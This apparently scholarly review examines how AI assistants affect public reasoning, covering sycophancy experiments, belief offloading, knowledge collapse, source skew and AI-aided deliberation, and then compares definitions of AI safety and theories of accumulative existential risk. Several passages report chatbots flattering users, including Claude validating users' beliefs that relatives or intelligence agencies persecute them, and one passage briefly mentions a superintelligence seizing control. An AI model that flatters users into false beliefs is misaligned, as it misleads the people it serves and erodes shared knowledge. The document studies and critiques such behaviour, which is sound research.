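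Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Their explanation fits investment decisions better than personal quarrels, because a chatbot may tell an investor something new but hears only the user's side of a fight with a sister.

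Competition could push companies to make their assistants more flattering, but the evidence is mixed. Participants found Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and a comparison of 102 other models showed no rise in sycophancy over time. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told a model to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer, this version was accurate 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the ordinary model. But real users rated it less respectful and less satisfying. People seem to like roughly the amount of flattery they already get, so a company that removed much of it might get lower ratings.

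Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions after talking to the different versions. But only 200 people discussed opinions, split among four versions, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Experiments like these also miss the rare users whom flattery seriously harms. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's model Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for disempowerment, defined as holding false beliefs, making value judgments that are not authentically one's own, or acting against one's values. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In some of these, Claude told users they were right to think relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting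 them. Claude distorted beliefs mainly by validating what users already thought, and less often by inventing falsehoods.

The rate is low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 like this. Most of the figures describe potential harm, because researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone went on to believe or do. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, which they consider a lower bound. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual, so a company that trained on those ratings would be rewarding such conversations.

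None of these studies shows whether flattery also damages the way people reason with one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which reports experiments with flattering and neutral versions of GPT-4o, suggests one way it could. If people get used to an assistant that agrees with them, they may lose patience with neighbours who don't, and deliberation depends on that patience.

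### Handing over judgment

People have always used tools to spare themselves mental work, for example by writing down a phone number instead of memorising it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* describes a special case in which the tool supplies a belief. It counts as belief offloading only if a person adopts the belief because of what the AI produced, then reasons or acts on it, and keeps doing so in other situations.

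The paper's example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. The chatbot suggests Waitrose, a supermarket with a posh reputation. The newcomer keeps shopping there, and others gradually come to see them as posh, as do they themselves. Their own values might have led them to the cheaper Aldi instead. If they had asked for a nearby shop with good prices, they would have set the standard themselves and left only the search to the chatbot. The paper is conceptual, so it does not estimate how often beliefs form this way.

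Sharma and colleagues give a reason not to treat every lost skill as a harm. Sailors who use satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars, but they still know where they are and get where they want to go. Sharma and colleagues worry about people who hand over decisions that express their values. Some users asked Claude for complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and apparently sent the messages word for word. A few later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

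The clearest experiment on lost skills comes from schools. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot interface to GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. They did 127% better than the students without AI on the practice problems, and about as well as them on the exam.

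The harm therefore depended on how the assistant worked, which a developer could change. But the experiment followed students for a few lessons in one subject. It cannot show whether adults who ask an assistant about politics for ten years become worse at judging political claims, or whether enough other people would keep that skill.

### How useful advice could erode shared knowledge

Offloading may greatly harm a community even when it does not harm the individuals who do it. The knowledge-collapse model by Acemoglu and colleagues shows when this happens. In the model, people acquire general knowledge and knowledge of their own circumstances through the same effort.

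Let X be the community's stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely it can estimate the facts that matter to everyone. Let e be the effort a person puts into learning. How precisely the person knows their own circumstances is

Y = s + a·e + τ,

where s is what they know without trying, a·e is what they learn through effort, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's personal advice. In the simplest version of the model, the person's payoff is

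G(X) · G(Y) − (cost of effort),

where G is the probability that an estimate is close enough to be useful. Because the two probabilities multiply, knowing your own circumstances is worthless if you have no general knowledge. For instance, a doctor who has noted every symptom still can't treat a disease that nobody understands.

General knowledge passes to the next generation according to

1/X′ = 1/(X + b·N·e) + d,

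where N is the number of people who pool what they learn, b is how much each unit of effort adds, and d is how fast the world changes. Without new effort, X shrinks, because old knowledge goes out of date.

If the AI's advice improves, each person knows their own circumstances better, so further study adds less. For example, if people could judge their circumstances well enough 68% of the time without study, and advice raised this to 95%, the benefit of a first small amount of study would fall by about 89%. People sensibly study less and, at first, decide better. But they contribute less to general knowledge, which becomes outdated as the world changes. Study then helps even less, because G(X) multiplies everything a person learns, and the next generation studies even less.

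Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how much people cut their effort when its benefit falls. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this response by an elasticity, ε, meaning that a 1% fall in the benefit from a little more effort reduces effort by about ε%. Near collapse, the effort needed to maintain general knowledge, X, is proportional to X². The benefit from effort is proportional to the square root of X, so people choose effort proportional to X^(ε/2), which falls faster than the effort needed if ε is above 4. For example, if X halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. People cut their effort to a half if ε is 2, so knowledge recovers, but to an eighth if ε is 6, so knowledge keeps falling.

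| Elasticity of effort | Advice below the critical accuracy | Advice above the critical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | Knowledge stays high if it starts above a tipping point, and otherwise vanishes | Knowledge vanishes from any starting point |
| Below 4 | There is no critical accuracy: knowledge settles at a level that falls as advice improves | The same |

If the elasticity is high, the change can be sudden, because a small improvement in advice may make a high-knowledge society impossible. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could in this case suppress the advice until general knowledge recovered, then permit it up to a limit. If the elasticity is low, there is no tipping point, but extremely accurate advice would still drive general knowledge, and with it welfare, towards zero.

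The model's result depends heavily on several assumptions. Nobody in the model is rewarded for adding to general knowledge, which arises only as a by-product of people solving their own problems. Real societies pay scientists, teachers and reporters to produce it, and could pay them more. The basic model also assumes that AI does not help people pool their knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if AI does improve pooling, the harm from falling effort can still outweigh the benefit, but only if the improvement is not too fast. The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge of its own. This is least plausible in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check an answer, and more plausible in local politics, where somebody has to gather information in person.

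Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the elasticity, but they cite evidence for the early steps. Activity fell on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, as people turned to AI for the same help. People also read and edited Wikipedia less on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Many of the questions people stopped taking to these sites may already have been answered elsewhere, so the declines don't show that programmers or the public now know less.

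### Do shared assistants make people think alike?

One reason to expect homogenization is that everyone who asks a model a question draws from the same distribution of answers. The training described above narrows that distribution. A higher β concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answers, so less popular answers become rare even if many people would have found them good.

In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories were also more similar to one another than those written without AI. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a similar result for essays written with ChatGPT.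 Neither finding shows that political arguments are narrowing across a country, where people also talk to friends, read newspapers and use different assistants.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives more direct evidence that people's decisions converge, and shows why convergence is hard to judge. On a forecasting task, people whose answers move closer together may be moving towards the truth. But the chatbot brought answers together about as much on questions with no correct answer, such as how much to give a stranger. On those questions, the same measured convergence could mean that participants reasoned better because they had thought of more considerations, or that a single model had reduced the variety in their answers by drawing both generous and mean people towards the middle.

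Feedback loops could increase either sameness or disagreement. In one such loop, people publish text that a model helped them write, developers train new models on it, and those models help people write more. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose rare material first and eventually degenerate. Other researchers found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this. But keeping old text doesn't add new opinions from people who have never used an assistant.

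The loop also operates without training, because assistants look things up. In an audit using 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment, about 16% of the sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited were AI-generated. A user who sees three citations may take them for independent confirmation when a similar model wrote all three.

Another loop runs inside a single conversation, when a user states a suspicion, the assistant confirms it, and the user returns with a stronger version. Sharma and colleagues found this escalation in most of the groups of conversations they examined for distorted beliefs. Such loops would lead to fragmentation, because users start with different suspicions and the assistant reinforces each one.

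Researchers disagree about which tendency will be stronger. Conlon and Schwardmann's results favour convergence, at least with current models. They note that an earlier experiment on four divisive political issues found no effect from standard models, although explicitly sycophantic ones sometimes shifted people's attitudes. Kotran (2026) answers "Definitely maybe" to the title question of *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, a newsletter essay prompted partly by a simulation in the *Financial Times*.

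A shared AI assistant could narrow the range of arguments people consider while also polarizing their opinions. Suppose two neighbours ask the same assistant about a plan for new housing. It gives both the same four considerations, then tells one that she is right to support the plan and the other that he is right to oppose it. The neighbours now rely on a narrower range of arguments but are surer of opposite conclusions. A survey that measured only support for the plan would show the polarization but not the similarity in their reasons. Researchers would have to measure the variety of reasons separately from the spread of opinions.

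### Hidden choices of sources

An assistant's answers also depend on which sources its developer lets it find. In *Invisible Source Skew* (2026), Kate Klonick, a law professor, and Renée DiResta, who studies how information spreads online, argue that routine product decisions at AI companies are changing what the public learns, and that outsiders can hardly see it happen.

Their main example is Reddit, which holds a vast archive of ordinary people's conversations. A company that tracks citations reported that Reddit supplied 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers in late July and early August 2026, among the largest shares of any website. By mid-August its share had fallen to 0.52%. OpenAI gave no public explanation. After a similar fall in September 2025, analysts spent weeks investigating whether an obscure change to Google's search engine had caused it.

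Sources can also decay without anyone noticing. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI of Elon Musk's xAI, appears not to have updated any article since April 2026, and more than 13,000 suggested corrections are waiting for review. Other AI systems have cited it an estimated 356,000 times, so its errors can reach people who have never heard of it. Klonick and DiResta's last example is training data. Google bid $10 million for the internal records of the bankrupt airline Spirit, including about 100 million emails. Healthy companies don't sell their emails, so what models learn about business may come disproportionately from companies that failed.

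Klonick and DiResta object that the old gatekeepers were easier to check. Newspaper readers know which newspaper they are reading and can buy another, but ChatGPT users had no way to know that Reddit, a major source, had almost disappeared. The public is then less able to check what it is told, even if the answers stay just as good. Klonick and DiResta do not show that the answers became less accurate. Dropping Reddit might have improved them, and a source's share of citations is only a rough guide to its influence.

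Some variety remains because assistants draw on different sources. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the sources five models used when asked about the 2026 Senate races, and found that Grok relied heavily on the *New York Times* and Claude on Wikipedia. But most people do not compare assistants, and when the most popular one changes its sources, the change affects hundreds of millions of people at once.

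### AI that helps people deliberate

An assistant that draws on many people's views can also help them understand one another. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system they called the Habermas Machine. Members of small British groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one with the broadest predicted support. The members criticised it, and the system revised it.

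More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms instead of simply following the majority. However, participants exchanged views only through the AI, so a deliberative democrat might object that it had taken over part of the process it was meant to support.

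Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, propose a more limited role for AI, in which it supports discussion but stays out of the formal decision. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, because they need venues, payments and trained facilitators. AI could let far more people take part by prompting them to reflect before they post, summarising thousands of contributions, and keeping discussion civil. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland would judge these systems by the quality of the discussion rather than by how long people stay or how satisfied they are. Naveed and Fain's results support not using satisfaction as the measure, since people found the more accurate assistant less satisfying.

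Enríquez, Pei and Pentland warn that language models tend to underrepresent minority views when they summarise. A human facilitator might also overlook an unusual objection, but one in the next town might notice it. If every council used the same model for its summaries, they might all overlook it.

Fact-checking can divide the work in a similar way. Since 2025, the social network X has let AI programs draft Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under misleading posts. Human raters still decide which notes to publish, and a note needs support from raters who usually disagree. AI can supply many more corrections, as it supplied the facts in the debunking experiments, without deciding which ones the public sees. This safeguard would weaken if raters began asking the same model which notes to approve.

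### Why the net effect is unknown

Nobody yet knows whether shared assistants make public reasoning better or worse on balance. Almost all the experiments measure individuals, and Condorcet's theorem shows that groups can make worse decisions even when individuals improve, if people make the same mistakes. How often that happens depends on how many people rely on one assistant for the same question and how much they reason for themselves, which no experiment here has measured.

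The gains also appear sooner than the losses. An investor gets better advice today, while a decline in what the community knows might take a generation to appear. Early studies would therefore tend to find benefits whether or not the pessimists were right, so good early results are only weak evidence against them.

A comparison group is also hard to find. Conlon and Schwardmann report that a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so few societies remain untouched, and those that do differ in many other ways. As with the floods of comments, no single organisation has records of both what assistants told people and what those people did next.

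Researchers could learn much more by assigning assistants to groups instead of individuals. They could give all the members of some juries or local committees the same assistant, give members of others a mix of assistants, and give the rest none. They could compare how accurate each group's decisions were, how many distinct arguments its members raised, and how many planted errors they caught. Such a trial would test for homogenization and offloading over weeks or months. To detect a slow loss of shared knowledge, researchers would need to track its sources for years, for example by counting how many people still write encyclopedia articles, answer strangers' questions and report on council meetings.

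## Whether AI safety should be defined by harm or by catastrophe

A trial that gave juries and local committees different assistants would count as AI safety research on some definitions of the field but not on others. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a definition that would include it. They compare three:

- *The Safety Conception.* A research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems.
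- *The Catastrophic Conception.* AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future AI systems.
- *The Engineering Conception.* AI safety applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. Engineers identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely it is and reduce the risk.

People often define AI safety broadly, as preventing harm, but in practice focus on catastrophe. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks, such as human extinction.

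Harding and Kirk-Giannini aren't trying to report how people use the term. They ask which concept it would be best to have, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The best definition of AI safety is the one that best serves two purposes: explaining what unites the field's central research, and helping to reduce the harm that AI causes.
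2. The Safety Conception unites that research better than any narrower or wider definition.
3. A research community organised around the Safety Conception would prevent more harm than one organised in any other way.
4. Therefore the Safety Conception is the best definition, and researchers on social harms and catastrophic harms should work together and both advise governments.

### What unites the field

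The case for the second premise starts from the technical work of AI safety researchers. Most of it consists of experiments on existing models, and the methods are much the same whatever the size of the harm. A language model produces hate speech because its training text contained it, and it produces instructions for a bomb for the same reason. A definition that mentions only future catastrophes would arbitrarily count some of this work as AI safety and exclude the rest.

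The Engineering Conception also leaves out central work, such as the theoretical argument that intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. A definition wider than the Safety Conception would include projects that don't aim to reduce harm, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini can't see what would then unify the field.

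Silva and Oduro provide some support for this premise. In their sample, 72% of safety papers were mainly about interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training. Only one was mainly about biological risk. But they read only titles and abstracts, and a researcher may study interpretability out of fear of superintelligence without saying so in the abstract. A defender of the Catastrophic Conception could say that this fear unites the field.

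The Safety Conception might also be too broad. It implies that an economist who studies how to help workers displaced by AI is doing AI safety. Similarly, if medicine included everything that aims to prevent disease, people who lay sewers would be doctors. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can accept this breadth, since they allow a project to belong to several disciplines at once, and public health does include sewers. But the more the field includes, the less people can infer from its name about what its members know.

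### Whether a broad label would reduce harm

To defend the third premise, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community organised around each conception. In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks projects by how much harm it expects them to prevent and consults experts according to how much they know about preventing harm. In the other two scenarios it does the same, but in one it considers only catastrophic harms from future systems, and in the other only engineering methods. They conclude that each restriction would probably make the community less effective.

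This comparison assumes much of what it needs to show. Someone who chooses well from all the options will do at least as well as someone who chooses well from half of them. But the Safe Scenario stipulates that the community chooses well, and defining AI safety broadly doesn't guarantee that it will.

Suppose a funder can make ten grants. Ten projects on catastrophic harm would each prevent 10 units of harm. Of 90 projects on other harms, two would prevent 15 units each and the rest 1 unit each. A funder that supported only work on catastrophe would prevent 100 units. A funder that could support both kinds of work, and knew how much harm each project would prevent, would choose the best two of the 90 and eight of the ten, preventing 110 units. But if it could not tell the 90 projects apart and divided its grants equally between the two groups to be fair, it would prevent only about 57 units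 on average.

The broad definition would do more good if each project on catastrophe prevented only 1 unit. The narrow funder would then prevent 10 units and the uninformed broad funder about 12. Which definition does more good therefore depends on how well funders can judge projects and which kind they tend to overrate.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that catastrophic risks would get less attention. They reply that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority. A community that ranks projects by harm prevented would still put this work first if it prevented more harm than other work, and should not otherwise. They suspect that it does not prevent more harm.

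The reply is sound for the ideal community, but another of their arguments makes it less convincing for a real one. They point out that work on existing systems is much easier to assess than work on future ones. Reviewers who try to reward merit may therefore favour whatever shows results soonest, which would disadvantage research on both catastrophe and slow damage to public reasoning. A broad label might then mostly benefit projects with quick, countable results, such as reducing rude answers.

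Their complaint about gatekeeping holds up better because it doesn't depend on perfect priorities. If two teams ran the same experiment on a current model, only the team that linked its result to future systems would be doing AI safety under the Catastrophic Conception. Mostly, teams already worried about catastrophe will make this link. Silva and Oduro describe a real case in which a boundary may hide useful findings. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, and even alignment training, harmed some users, especially speakers of African American English. The papers appeared as ethics research, although the faults they found were in safety measures.

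Harding and Kirk-Giannini want ethics and safety researchers to publish in the same places, companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders to accept proposals that never mention catastrophe. Sharing conferences may achieve little by itself. About 66% of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's sample already appeared at the general machine-learning and language conferences that published 97% of the safety papers. Roytburg and Miller studied many of the same conferences and found little collaboration between the fields. They suggest stronger measures, such as conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, and tests that score a model on both fairness and resistance to attack.

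### Power and legitimacy

Harding and Kirk-Giannini grant that even the Safety Conception leaves some things out. Much of the ethics of AI concerns power and legitimacy, and is hard to describe as harm reduction. The two also exclude work whose main aim is justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and work that uses AI to improve human life, for instance through new forms of political representation. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine would probably fall outside the field because its purpose is to help people agree.

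Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe in a footnote that AI safety research usually takes for granted that an outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure it, so work that challenges either assumption often lies outside the field. This exclusion is awkward for research on public reasoning, where the hard part is establishing what counts as harm and whether it can be measured. An engineer who measured how far assistants had narrowed political argument would be doing AI safety, but a philosopher who asked whether the narrowing was a loss might not be, even though the engineer needs the answer. The better reading of their definition seems to be one that counts the philosopher's work as preparation for reducing harm, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini do with some philosophical work on fairness and privacy.

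Legitimacy is harder to fit into either definition. *The Conscience Fallacy* objects that a developer selects the risks it will consider, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, and so decides which risks are tolerable when society should decide. The objection would be fair even if the developer set every threshold perfectly and nobody came to harm. Casper, in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, adds that AI companies benefit from describing catastrophic risk as a problem of technical alignment, because achieving their alignment goals could bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions.

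A field doesn't have to cover everything that matters, and political philosophers can study legitimacy as part of their own field. Leaving it out of AI safety becomes a problem if governments rely on AI safety experts for advice about AI in general. Governments would then hear about harms, but perhaps not about who should have the right to decide.

### Concept creep

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how the meaning of safety has expanded but does not recommend a definition. The paper takes "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, for example, bullying meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. It later came to include milder acts, such as unintentional or unrepeated ones, which Haslam calls vertical creep. It also came to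 include new kinds of case, such as bullying among adults at work or through online messages, which he calls horizontal creep.

Fearnley and Habli use safety science's dominant definition as their baseline, under which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. The concept of AI safety has crept vertically to include milder effects on mood and wellbeing, and horizontally to include existential risk and systemic injustice, meaning harm to whole communities or social structures. Their examples of systemic injustice include AI-generated propaganda eroding democratic processes.

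On Fearnley and Habli's account, both catastrophe and damage to democracy are late additions to safety. This usefully counters the idea that extinction is the field's natural subject and that other harms do not belong in it. The account is less convincing about extinction, since killing everyone plainly harms human health. It is more convincing about the loss of human control and autonomy, which existential risk also includes and older safety standards did not consider.

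The direction of the creep also depends on where one starts. *Alignment and Safety Part One: What Is AI Safety?*, an online post by a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute, starts with the community that feared extinction. According to the post, this community adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015 and added ordinary engineering problems, such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing, to make its concern respectable. When the name became too diluted, some members coined "AI existential safety".

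Fearnley and Habli find two benefits in expanding the definition of safety. Risk managers have to consider how different harms interact over a system's whole life, and developers have to explain which harms they mean when they write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The second benefit is modest, since developers have to explain this partly because the word "safety" no longer makes it clear.

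Defining AI safety broadly leads to quarrels between factions and makes the term less meaningful. After the British government's AI summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas remarked that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti, in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, compared this to asking the American workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and find jobs for laid-off workers. Fearnley and Habli also warn of safetywashing, in which a company presents an ordinary model improvement as an advance in safety.

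Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite safetywashing as a reason to define AI safety by harm rather than catastrophe. They fear that companies will talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation now. But companies could exploit either definition, so safetywashing is a poor reason to prefer one over the other.

A broad definition can also make AI safety easier to attack politically. According to the former research director's post, the Trump administration and technology interests conflated AI safety with "wokeness" and used this to dismiss widely shared worries about unemployment and extinction, which was easier because of early efforts to remove racial and gender bias from chatbots. If so, a broad definition could make some harms harder to address. But the director is unsure how well the tactic worked, and people who dislike regulation could criticize a narrow field too.

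Fearnley and Habli decline to call the expansion progress or regress. They think a concept of safety that covers everything would be useless in practice, and one confined to traditional safety science might miss serious harms. They advise people to say what they mean by safety, which is sensible but doesn't settle what a funder or conference should accept.

### Psychological harm but not systemic harm

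Fearnley and Habli do take a side in *Risk of What?*, an earlier draft written with eight other researchers (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025). They would add psychological harm to the physical harms that safety engineers already consider, but would leave systemic harms, such as the erosion of democratic norms, to AI ethics, a wider field that they think includes safety.

The main reason Fearnley and colleagues give is practical. A safety engineer has to identify a risk, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable. Systemic harms develop slowly and indirectly, and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so nobody can detect them by examining a model's outputs. They call the difficulties this poses for existing methods intractable, and share Tasioulas's worry that the field would become overloaded.

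Psychological harm, they argue, is more manageable. Clinicians already have ways to measure distress, and Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 set a legal precedent by defining harm as "physical or psychological". They illustrate the method with a bow-tie diagram, which has an unwanted event in the middle, such as a chatbot's abusive answer. Causes such as poor monitoring go on the left, along with measures to prevent them, like more testing. Consequences such as distress go on the right, along with measures to limit them, like capping how long vulnerable people can use the chatbot.

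The proposal would include some of the harm that sycophancy and manipulation do to individuals, but it fits epistemic harm awkwardly because Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress. A user whom a chatbot has flattered into a false belief may feel good. They also mention "cognitive atrophy" as a harm to investigate, which could cover people who lose the ability to judge claims for themselves. But the proposal would mostly miss a decline in public reasoning that caused no distress.

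The line Fearnley and colleagues draw between psychological and systemic harm is also less firm than it looks. One of their examples is Dora, an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians see only difficult ones and may burn out. Dora would be working as intended, and the harm would come from how the hospital divided the work. Fearnley and colleagues count this as psychological harm because it ends in a clinician's exhaustion, but it arises indirectly, as do the systemic harms they find so hard to assess.

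Safety engineering has expanded before. Fearnley and colleagues note that it came to include ecological damage and pollution, which can also be slow, indirect and dependent on politics. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes how car makers once blamed accidents on drivers and roads. Safety campaigners drew attention to the "second collision", in which the occupants hit the inside of the car. Looking beyond the car's mechanical performance gave engineers a practical problem to solve, and seat belts were a good remedy. These precedents suggest that the limits of today's methods should make safety engineers cautious about what they promise, but are a weak reason to restrict the field's scope permanently.

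### Reviews and manifestos

One way to approach the question is to look at what AI safety researchers publish. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666. They added 117 papers by following citations from eleven influential works. They then selected 383 papers from the combined set and sorted them into eight types of risk.

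The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails on a blurred image. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers on existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary technological safety and that the field should welcome people with many motives, including those who work on existential risk.

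Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is good evidence that people were doing a lot of safety work without thinking about extinction. But a search for "robust" will find papers on robust classifiers, and the review omits the online forums where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. It also predates most research on chatbots. Silva and Oduro put the reliability of ordinary systems in a separate category, so the papers they count as safety research look quite different. Each review's results reflect how its authors defined safety before they began counting. The variety that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found is also mostly technical, so it does little to show that public reasoning already belongs to the field.

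In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) objected that AI companies were investing heavily in safety research while cutting the trust and safety teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and asked for a sociotechnical one, in which researchers study an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. They wanted safety to include protecting human rights, social justice and democracy.

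This goes further than Harding and Kirk-Giannini by making the pursuit of power part of the subject. It has also attracted people from both sides. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports on a meeting between safety researchers and specialists in fairness and accountability. The contributors to Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, include Kirk-Giannini and Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute, which is known for its warnings about extinction. But "sociotechnical" describes a way of studying AI, not which harms deserve study. A researcher could apply it to bioweapons alone by asking who has access to a laboratory.

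### Three projects

The definitions can be compared by applying them to three projects: a test of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon, a study of whether chatbots flatter users who ask for political advice, and a survey of how much people trust the news.

| What defines AI safety | Bioweapon test | Study of flattery in political advice | Survey of trust in news |
|---|---|---|---|
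| Any harm from AI | Included | Included | Included if it aims to reduce harm from AI |
| Catastrophe from future AI | Included if the results bear on future models | Included only if linked to a catastrophe | Included only if linked to a catastrophe |
| Methods of safety engineering | Included | Included if it looks for faults and tests remedies | Doubtful |
| Harm to health, property or the environment | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
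| Physical or psychological harm | Included | Included only for psychological harm to users | Excluded |
| Sociotechnical approach | Included | Included | Included if it studies the part AI plays |

The bioweapon test is the easiest to classify as AI safety, but not every definition includes it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding *unintended* harm to individuals, environments or institutions. A terrorist intends the harm, so on a strict reading the test belongs to security, while the study of flattery belongs to safety because nobody intends the chatbot to mislead voters. That classification is the opposite of what someone would expect if they thought weapons were the core of AI safety and public reasoning a distraction.

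Whether a study of flattery counts as AI safety research may depend on how its introduction presents the result. Suppose researchers ask a chatbot about a tax plan, first as a supporter and then as an opponent, and count how often its assessment changes to suit them. They could present the result as a sign that training teaches models to seek approval instead of telling the truth, which might be disastrous in a much more capable system. Or they could present it as harm to voters. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only the first version would count, although the experiment and the remedy would be the same. This is a good reason to prefer the Safety Conception for deciding what the field's conferences should accept.

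The survey shows the limits of that definition. A team that used it to find out whether AI-generated videos had made people distrust genuine reports would be doing AI safety research, but a broadcaster that used the same questions to learn how viewers rated its presenters would not. The team would still have to show that AI had caused this distrust and that it extended to reliable sources, not just unreliable ones. Calling the survey AI safety research might help the team get a grant or a hearing from officials, but it would not provide that evidence.

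## Whether damage to public reasoning can lead to catastrophe

Someone who defines AI safety as preventing catastrophe could still include damage to public reasoning if that damage can lead to a catastrophe. Several researchers argue that it can. Most of them mean an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. That is a far higher threshold than the one in OpenAI's framework, which is thousands of deaths.

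### Many small harms instead of one disaster

People who study existential risk usually imagine a single event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this view the decisive hypothesis. It also proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller, interacting disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) had already questioned linking existential risk only to very advanced AI.

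Kasirzadeh illustrates the steps with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out and regional conflicts grow into wars. The cyberattack triggers the collapse, but epistemic harm makes recovery harder, because people who distrust one another after years of disinformation struggle to restore order.

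The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability for it. She also leaves open how to set the threshold beyond which a society is too fragile, so a government could not use the theory to work out how close its society was to that threshold.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and gives the example of Covid, which spread from one region to the whole world. But a shock can reach everywhere without making recovery impossible, and most societies did recover from Covid. Connections also help people recover, since a country with working factories can send generators to one without power. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (MIT Stone Center, 2026) reports that in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of knowledge collapse, larger and better-connected communities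 are less likely to lose their shared knowledge.

### Crises that weaken the response to other crises

A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides the argument that AI could cause one into three claims:

- AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment.
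- These harms will interact, and so do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The total will cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe.

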